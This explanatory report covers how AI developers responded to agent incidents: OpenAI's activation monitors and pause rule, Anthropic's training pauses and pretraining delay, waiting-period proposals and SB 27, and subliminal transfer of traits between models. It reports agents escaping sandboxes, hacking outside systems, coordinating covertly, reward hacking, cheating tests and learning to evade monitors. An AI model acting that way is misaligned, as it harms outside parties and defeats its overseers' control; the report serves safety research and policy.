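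In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which become more sophisticated and expensive at each stage. The investigators check the model's reasoning, tool use and whole sequence of actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern.

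If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Most importantly, this rule shifts the burden of proof to those who want a run to continue. A team that doesn't know what an agent is doing would normally let the run continue while watching it. Under the new rule, uncertainty after half an hour is enough reason to stop. The rule also spares an engineer from having to decide alone whether a strange log entry justifies interrupting an expensive run. However, it will stop some harmless runs.

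People still have to carry out the pause, although Nolan (2026) describes it as automatic in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases as a goal. The alert alone may take up to half an hour, so an agent could have about an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause. That would have been quick enough in July, when the attack took days to develop, but an hour may not always be enough, because hundreds of agents took up one of the techniques within hours.

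OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in RL training or evaluations. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, which would help prevent another restart like the one in early July.

### Anthropic's pause of several weeks

Anthropic paused outside partners' cyber tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own cyber tests, and stopped training the models in higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. A single RL run uses many environments, so a company can remove the risky ones and continue with the rest. Anthropic did not say what share of its training stopped. Its products remained available throughout.

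Anthropic resumed its internal cyber tests once three measures were in place. It built a classifier, a model that sorts activity into safe and unsafe, to detect in real time when an agent aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cyber tests into more robust sandboxes and searched the transcripts of recent tests for earlier escapes. Among the tests that had used its sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems. It did find that models had exploited several badly configured sandboxes, though without compromising anything outside them.

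Outside partners had to commit to several practices before they could resume. Cyber tests should have no internet access by default, and the partner should verify this before every evaluation. The partner should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. During the test, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic.

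Two of the practices address specific features of the July incidents. Partners should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements about the environment, which may be false. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task tend to look for other ways to do it. OpenAI's agents had spent most of their discussion on tasks that none of its models had solved.

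Training needed a different version of the classifier. If a model loses reward when a monitor catches it misbehaving during RL, it may learn to avoid getting caught instead of behaving better. Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid creating this incentive, then deployed it in the higher-risk environments. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed an updated classifier.

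Anthropic had interrupted training for narrower reasons earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of RL on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training. If it had found the problem only at the end of the run, it would have had to discard far more training or try to train the habits away.

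In April Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated each one only after it had been fixed. Anthropic did not describe the freeze as a halt to training, and a freeze on changes does not necessarily require one. The freeze did not catch every problem, as human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms and faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Reviewers could make the same mistake with the environments still awaiting manual review in August.

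Both companies kept launching models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 around the time it disclosed its pause, and OpenAI was preparing to release Astra. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Fable 5.1 had probably finished training some time before, and holding it back would have made sense only if new problems had emerged. This seems mostly right, because a pause in RL addresses what unfinished models might do or learn. The argument is weaker if faulty environments contributed to the July incidents, as Anthropic suspects, because Fable 5.1 presumably trained in some of the same environments. Customers do at least get the model with its safeguards on.

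### Anthropic's delay to pretraining

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, and it delayed mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies needed to slow down enough to develop it safely.

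The delay affects the start of pretraining for one model. Existing Claude models remained available, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic could continue RL on models it had already pretrained, and its researchers could keep running experiments and improving their methods, although it moved more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety and security.

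ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The restart therefore depends on safety progress as well as the date, but Anthropic itself judges whether that progress is sufficient.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". He reasoned that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead. He also has support from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, the models make about as much progress on such tasks in six weeks as they did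 in three months a year earlier.

A model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gave a very different figure. Using it, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. He expected Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research to slow progress more, if the company applied it throughout the period of rapid AI progress.

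Both views can be right, because Amodei was talking about how late one model would be, while Lifland was estimating how much later AI would become dangerous. The second delay depends on all the research Anthropic does in the meantime. By January its researchers will have had six more weeks to improve their methods, so a run that starts then should produce a better model than one started in November would have. By the time the delayed model arrives, much of the progress that would have followed it will already have happened.

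Anthropic loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. A calculation much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model gives a rough estimate of that loss. If the new model multiplies research speed by s and arrives 42 days late, with everything else unchanged, Anthropic's research falls behind by 42 × (1 − 1/s) days. The setback is about 2.4 days for a model that makes research 6% faster (s = 1.06) and 14 days for one that makes it 50% faster (s = 1.5).

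The result therefore depends heavily on how useful the next model would be to AI research, and on whether progress continues without it. Some research can't be done well on a small scale, and moving skilled staff to safety work should slow capability work further. For these reasons, the true delay could easily be longer than three days, but it would have to be many times longer to reach six weeks.

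Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a wait before using new models for research also has a limited effect on progress, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They too used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently support Lifland's.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a pretrained model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that predict better than a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Pachocki acknowledged that such a limit would not account for advances outside pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concluded that the limit would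 be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing, and that companies could game the measure.

If research continues and the delay barely slows the arrival of dangerous capabilities, it probably doesn't set Anthropic back far in the race either, which is awkward for Amodei's argument. The company may lose some sales while a rival has the newer model, but it keeps most of what its researchers learn. "Very substantial" therefore describes the delay to a product more accurately than the delay to the technology.

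A pretraining delay can still reduce risk without slowing progress much. If Anthropic finishes its security work before the run starts, the new weights will be harder to steal from the first day. By this argument, finishing the work before the delay ends matters more than whether the delay lasts six weeks or eight.

### What outsiders could check

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the August pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

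His criticism of ad hoc decisions applies more to some measures than to others. OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical threshold, so its response to Astra was at least partly predictable. The two-week RL pause and Anthropic's suspension of risky environments look more like improvised reactions. Roon, a commentator on X whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but asked the companies to act before an incident next time. Anthropic did so in November, though it still chose the length and the standard itself.

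Verification of the pauses was weak throughout. METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 agent transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Forlini reported. Their review could help explain why the agents attacked, but it could not establish which training runs OpenAI stopped afterwards or for how long.

Outsiders could know little about Anthropic's pause at the time. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after the July incidents, so the pause was probably still under way or only just over on 19 August. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*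 (Mills and Sabin, 2026) pointed out the change from its earlier position. Anthropic had argued only that there was no immediate need to pause as long as a developer followed its guardrails. This did not quite deny a pause, but someone reading the 19 August statement would hardly have guessed that Anthropic had paused any training.

The November delay raised a similar doubt. In the comments on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining a group of models and be moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham after such a public statement. That offers some protection, but only if an employee knows the training schedule and is willing to reveal it.

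By then Anthropic had a better way to settle the question, because it had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. An evaluator who could see the company's plans from before the decision could check whether it had scheduled the run for November. The evaluator would also need records of how the company was using its computing power to check that it had not started a similar run under another name.

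## Waiting before a new model helps to build the next one

When Anthropic announced its delay to pretraining, it also promised to wait a short time after training each new frontier model before using it to develop better ones. Amodei calls this a waiting period, and others call it a deployment lag. During the wait, the developer can test the new model, use it for safety work and, under most versions of the idea, sell it. Research on the successor continues with people and older models.

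### An example with dates

Suppose a developer already uses model A for research and finishes training model B on 1 March 2027. Under a 60-day rule, B cannot help with its successor, model C, until 30 April. Testers spend March and April looking for faults in B, and customers may already be using it. Meanwhile, the researchers working on C keep using A.

How late C will be depends on how much more B speeds up the research than A does. Say the researchers work 1.5 times as fast with A as they would without AI, and twice as fast with B, and that C requires 240 days of unaided work. Without the rule, they would use B from the start and finish in 120 days, on 29 June. With the rule, they would do 90 days' worth of work with A in the first 60 days and the other 150 days' worth with B in the next 75, finishing on 14 July, so the 60-day wait would delay C by only 15 days.

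As with Anthropic's delay to pretraining, the delay to C is the length of the wait times (1 − 1/s), where s is the factor by which research speeds up from A to B, here 4/3. A 14-day wait would delay C by 3.5 days. If B made research four times as fast instead of twice as fast, the 60-day wait would delay C by 37.5 days, so the rule slows progress most when each model is a big improvement on the last.

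C then also has to wait until 12 September. Without the rule, it could have started research on 29 June, so the developer gets its help 75 days late. The delay grows with each later generation.

Real developers don't improve their models in cleanly separated steps. If every checkpoint has to wait 60 days, researchers are in effect always working with the best model from two months ago.

### The argument for waiting

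The argument for waiting starts from the claim that models now do enough AI research that a better model would speed up the development of its successor. If developers used a misaligned model for this research before examining it properly, it could sabotage experiments or influence its successor's training. Waiting gives testers time to find the misalignment first.

Amodei puts more emphasis on speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should improve capabilities slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. He now describes the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", a line that Gould and Bostock quote. Testing a model and slowing research can require waits of quite different lengths. Two weeks of tests might reveal a serious fault but hardly slow research, while a nine-month wait would slow research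 even if the testers found nothing.

Testers may miss the fault if they spend the waiting period running the standard tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model built for long tasks. When a limited number of people inside the company used it, it failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and began monitoring its whole course of action before restoring limited use. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

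More capable models probably need longer tests. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, LessWrong, 2026) proposes starting with a 10-day wait and possibly raising it to 90 days, because some problems appear only over long tasks, when a model has a memory, or when many agents work together. Some of this happened in July, when OpenAI's agents pooled their discoveries on a message board.

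Under the exception for safety work, a developer could let a half-tested model write monitoring software or judge how other models behave. If the model turned out to be misaligned, it would have had access to the work that was supposed to catch it. The proposal by annawang avoids this risk by allowing only safety testing during the wait, but safety researchers then have to manage without the best model for that time.

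### How far AI speeds up AI research

The strongest evidence comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

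Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, so the extra chips may account for part of the gain. The estimate uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have made it only about 46% faster. Tadepalli says the main result does not depend on this formula.

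OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models. Doubling the share of completed tasks need not double the pace of research, since people still have to choose the experiments and wait for chips to run them.

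Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) covers an interview, published at the end of November, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

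AI therefore seems to speed up research a good deal at Anthropic, though perhaps less than METR thought, and by an uncertain amount at the other two companies. None of this evidence directly measures how much more a new model helps than the one before it, which is what matters for a waiting period, but OpenAI's figures come closest. If the rise from 23% to 46% was steady, agents two weeks behind the latest would complete about 1.5 percentage points fewer of these tasks, and agents 60 days behind about 6.5 points fewer. In October, a nine-month wait would have left OpenAI with agents from before March, which completed less than a quarter of the tasks.

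If Google DeepMind's October report is right, a waiting period would cost the company very little and barely slow it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* mentions this as a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object to the rule.

### Versions of the rule

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposed that future legislation include a waiting period for any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Amodei wanted a principled line between minor uses of AI that companies have relied on for years, such as writing code to filter data, and a future model that builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

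Anthropic's own experiment uses a much shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between this wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of commercial pressure, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. The company had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

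In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14-day wait, comparing Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. He assumes, and calls it optimistic, that self-improving AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and even that overstates the delay, because research continues while a model waits. The wait would therefore do very little to slow AI down. It is more defensible as practice, since Anthropic will have to decide which of its activities count as capability research and hold its staff to that decision.

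In August the AI Futures Project suggested that AI R&D should use only models trained at least nine months earlier. That would also delay when a model able to sabotage research, or to align its successor to itself, could get the chance to do so. A more complicated alternative limits capability instead of age, barring models that score above a certain level on an index from AI research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, call this a freeze.

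They were responding to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and argues for blocking internal deployment rather than moving computing power away from research. He mostly discusses this within a system where risk assessments decide what a company may do, so the block would presumably last until the assessors were satisfied. This is an advantage over a fixed wait, which ends on schedule even if testers have found a serious fault that nobody has repaired. But an auditor can check a date more easily than a judgement about risk, and a company under pressure can argue with the judgement. A minimum wait followed by an assessment would combine the two but cause more delay.

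Brinton proposes in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI* that developers use only publicly released models for internal research. A company eager to use a new model in its research would then have a reason to release it quickly, which is good for openness but less good if the model needs more testing.

### California's SB 27

On 8 December 2026 Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in the California legislature. It would require a waiting period from 1 April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they also describe its weaknesses in detail.

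The rule would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For a set time after the last change to such a model's weights, the developer could train it, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or run it for safety and security. The developer could not use it internally to automate frontier AI R&D, or use its output to materially improve frontier architectures or training processes. The bill does not yet specify the length of the wait. It would also cap the share of computing power that goes to frontier R&D.

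The most serious weakness is that models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations are exempt. Training methods improve quickly, so a small model trained last week may be better at research than a larger model that has already waited several months. A developer could comply with the law by training small models for its own researchers. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

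Startups would be another way around the rule. They could use a big developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and their results might reach the developer.

The law may also come too late. One AI Futures Project forecaster's median date for an AI that matches top human researchers in the field is May 2027, a month after the rule would take effect. The other forecasters' medians are later that year.

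### How much delay the models predict

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much a waiting period would delay full automation of AI research and automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
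|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

The delay is longer for later milestones, as one would expect if it builds up from one generation of models to the next. The delay to superintelligence is more than twice as long as the wait. Each day of waiting also adds slightly more delay in the short version, about 2.6 days compared with 2.1.

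For the 60- to 90-day figures, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, and he calls both assumptions generous. A rule that covered only major new models would probably achieve less, because researchers could use each minor upgrade immediately. For the 14-day figures, he assumes that the wait stays in force throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Lifland's numbers are medians of wide distributions, and he stresses that they are highly uncertain. They are most useful for comparing waits of different lengths.

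Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not achieve this, and 126 days is only about a third of a year. A tight limit on research computing power might cause a longer delay, since Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap would add one year. elifland and romeo would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period, because a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has most of its effect later, when AI is doing more of the research.

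### What counts as AI research

A waiting period requires someone to decide which jobs the new model may not do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, include any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running existing models to help with any of these. They admit that such work is hard to define precisely. Their priority is to prevent anyone from making large capability gains through work classed as harmless.

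Anthropic's wording is narrower because it covers only research "aimed at" improving capabilities. Suppose the new model spends its first two weeks building a difficult set of tests for dangerous cyber abilities. This work is intended for safety, but a month later another team could use the tests as an RL environment to train the successor. Better tools for running experiments raise the same problem, since safety and capability teams would both use them.

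The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. It also suggests a compromise in which a company sets aside a minimum share of its computing power for safety research and publishes the code and results, with limited exceptions. AI could assist with safety research only within this share. If a company used the share for capability research, its competitors would get the results for free. However, researchers may avoid using their most realistic code if they have to publish it.

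### Updates to a waiting model

Under SB 27, the waiting period starts at the last change to the weights. A developer that corrects a fault on day 50 of a 60-day wait would have to start the wait again, which gives it a reason to delay the correction. Starting the period at the first checkpoint would be worse, because a developer could register an early, weak version, continue training it for two months, and then use a much stronger model without any wait.

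A rule limited to "significantly greater capabilities", as Amodei proposes, would let small corrections through. It could also let through a series of small improvements that add up to a large one, if the regulator compared each version only with the previous one.

The proposal by annawang deals with most of this. A family of models comes under the rule as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so small steps can't add up unnoticed. The developer sends an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights) of each checkpoint it may want to use, and may use that checkpoint only after the set number of days. Training can continue in the meantime, so the developer can register checkpoints regularly and always have one whose wait is nearly over. If a model is already causing damage and a newly corrected one could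 counter it, the auditor can release the corrected model early for that purpose alone.

This version lets training of the next checkpoint continue, because blocking that too would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing and would add to the overhang.

### Data from the waiting model

A model can contribute to its successor without doing any research, because the text and code it produces can become training data. A waiting period that applied only to the model's own work would not cover this. SB 27 does restrict the use of output, but apparently only until the wait ends. A developer could then presumably have the new model produce data for some permitted purpose, store it for two months, and train the successor on it the day after the wait ends. To prevent this, the rule would have to bar training on data generated during the wait permanently, or at least until someone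 had tested the data for signs of the faults found in the model.

An outside company could also use the model to generate data and sell it to the developer, or the developer could train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project noticed this problem while working on a different rule, which would reserve most of a company's computing power for customers. The proposed remedy is for developers to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Developers would probably resist the second promise more, because customer records show where a model fails in real work.

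### Checking that a company waits

An auditor needs to know when the weights last changed, what the company used the model for, and where its output went. A registered hash helps establish the date. For the model's use and output, Dean and Larsen propose logs that record who ran each job, on which chips and with which model. The logs would also show which research jobs an internal model launched and whether that model's output fed into training. Outside auditors would check the company's account, and the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 supposedly harmless projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing power they used.

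Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could limit the error in a company's reported use of computing power to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough for a cap, but it is less reassuring for a waiting period, because a much better model could still make significant progress on research with 6% of the company's chips. Lifland's warning about unmonitored chips applies even to delays to internal deployment, which do not formally limit computing power.

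SB 27 is weak on verification. It would not require independent verification of companies' reports on their computing power until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the waiting period begins, and the regulator would have no power to audit before then. Only the state's Attorney General could enforce the law, through court orders and fines. For each day of each violation, the fine could reach $1 million or a still unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the Attorney General would first have to learn that a company had used a model too early, and in the first 18 months that would probably take a whistleblower.

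## Building a successor to a model found to be unsafe

Suppose a developer has stopped all use of its best model because the model is misaligned, but still wants a successor. It can retrain the faulty model, return to a checkpoint from before the fault appeared, or train a new model from scratch with changed methods. It can also resume using an older, weaker model for the research, and will probably have to do so whichever of the other options it chooses.

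### Four routes to a successor

The times below are rough estimates. They depend on the size of the model and on how early the developer noticed the fault.

| Route | Time needed | What the developer loses | How the fault could persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the faulty model | Weeks, perhaps a few months | Little capability, some computing power | Training suppresses it only in the situations testers thought of |
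| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Days to months | Whatever the model learned after that point | It began earlier than anyone noticed, or the same tasks teach it again |
| Train afresh with changed methods | Many months | The computing power spent on the old model, and probably much of the lead over rivals | Old data, tasks and graders carry it over |
| Rely on an older model | None to begin with, but later research takes longer | Research speed | The older model has a milder form of it and helps to build the successor |

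OpenAI retrained the long-task model whose internal use it had paused. The model had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, a result OpenAI announced around May 2026. By 20 July it had been back in limited use for several weeks, according to IT Brief New Zealand, and OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in that time. So the repair probably took weeks rather than many months. Retraining's weakness is that it starts from the faulty weights. If a model misbehaves in ten kinds of situation and testers have found six, training on those six may not fix the other four.

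Returning to a checkpoint loses little training if the developer catches the fault early. Anthropic lost only three days of RL when it rolled back Mythos Preview in February. OpenAI's research model, which was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, would have been harder to roll back. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during a training run, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July. A clean checkpoint might have been ten weeks old by then.

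There may also be no clean checkpoint to return to. If a fault appears suddenly and stays, a developer with 64 saved checkpoints can find the last good one by testing about six, halving the range each time. But the unauthorised communication between OpenAI's agents increased gradually, and OpenAI thinks it developed from training meant to make agents work together. Returning to a checkpoint from before that training would remove a useful skill along with the fault.

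A developer can sometimes train a successor without repeating every stage. If the fault came from RL, the developer can keep the pretrained model and redo the later stages. A new pretraining run is needed if the pretrained model is suspect, for instance because its training data included a lot of text from the faulty model, or if the changed methods apply to pretraining.

If research goes s times as fast with the suspended model as with an older one, a project that would have taken T days takes s × T days with the older model. In the earlier example of models A and B, s is 4/3, so a 90-day project takes 120 days. If s is 3.5, the same project takes 315 days. The delay from falling back is therefore fairly short when models improve in small steps, and very long when the suspended model was a big advance.

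### How faults pass between generations

A fault passes to a successor most directly through the weights. A successor developed from an existing model starts with everything that model learned and keeps whatever later training does not change. The risk is greatest when the unsafe model itself is retrained. A successor built from an earlier checkpoint inherits the fault only if the checkpoint already had it, and a model trained from scratch cannot inherit it through its weights.

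Reward signals can recreate a fault even if the successor inherits no weights. Before the July attack, for example, OpenAI's training had rewarded probing. Agents learned to probe when their intended tools were missing or broken, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In one case OpenAI found, an agent asked to recreate a software package exploited a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its answer and received a high reward. A completely new model trained on the same task would have the same opportunity and incentive to cheat. Anthropic's experiment with 80 faulty environments, described earlier, also suggests that this kind of cheating can spread to other behaviour.

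Developers often use one model to grade another's work during training. If the grader accepts and rewards confident false reports, the new model learns to write them. A developer that suspends a model from research work therefore also has to check whether it was grading other models.

The remaining way a fault can reach the successor is through training data generated by the faulty model. Some of that data will show the fault openly, such as code that cheats its own tests, and a developer can filter it out. Experiments since 2025 show that a model can also pass on traits through data that shows no visible sign of them.

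### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which later appeared in *Nature* under another title. They gave a copy of GPT-4.1, the "teacher", a trait by instructing it, for example, to love owls. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers and filtered out anything that might refer to the trait. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1, the "student", on the remaining numbers. As a control, they trained a second student on numbers from a copy of GPT-4.1 without the instruction.

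According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student model named the teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another experiment, the student learned to give harmful answers from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. According to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, the student advised a user who was fed up with their husband to murder him in his sleep.

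The effect mainly occurred when teacher and student were derived from the same base model. A preference for owls passed from one copy of GPT-4.1 to another, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

In a simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation for this, the teacher and student start from the same weights w, and giving the teacher its trait moves its weights to w + d. If d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix that records how much each output changes with each weight. One small step of training the student to match the teacher (with squared error) moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The dot product of this movement and d is η|Jd|², which can never be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the data is about. The argument fails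 if the student starts from different weights, because d then has no particular meaning for the student. It also doesn't show whether the effect will be large enough to notice.

Later work has mostly confirmed the effect, though it varies by model and trait. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with smaller models and added other traits. When asked about politicians, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Gemma showed a weaker effect, and Ministral almost none. For some animals, the preference fell. They also trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, so a developer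 that inspected such data would probably find nothing wrong with it.

Data other than numbers can also carry traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the text's meaning contradicted the trait.

A liking for owls is far from the faults that would make a developer suspend a model, so Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated traits in *Beyond Owls*, always with a teacher and student that shared a base model. In one test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on the teacher's number sequences, the student did so for 23.5% of female names and never for male ones. In another, the researchers altered a teacher so that it cheated in every game of chess against a computer opponent it could not beat fairly. The student trained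 on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training. Skills also passed to students, with one student's accuracy at counting letters rising from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The students always fell short of their teachers, and some experiments trained them on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words, which carry more information than finished text.

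The requirement that teacher and student share a base model is less strict than it first seemed. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students from small open research models, varying what teacher and student had in common. They counted a run as a transfer if the student was more likely to name the teacher's animal than every control student was. The table gives their results for the Pythia models, most of which had 160 million parameters.

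| What teacher and student share | Runs with transfer | Median rise in those runs | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |

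Different starting weights usually reduce the effect to almost nothing, but not always. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models of different sizes and architectures. Part of the explanation may simply be how often the teacher used each number. When they kept only those frequencies and otherwise drew the numbers at random, between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family.

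Tang and colleagues also got the effect in a Pythia model when they trained all its weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. The Pythia result shows that LoRA isn't necessary, at least in a small model, so a developer that trains all of a model's weights may still have to guard against the effect.

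The worst option is to retrain the faulty model, or an earlier checkpoint of it, on data that the faulty model produced, because teacher and student are then the same model or close relatives. Training a new model from scratch is much safer in this respect but doesn't remove the risk. Whichever route a developer takes, the simplest precaution is to discard the faulty model's output, which requires records of which model wrote what. Cloud and colleagues likewise recommend that safety evaluations include checks on where models and data come from.

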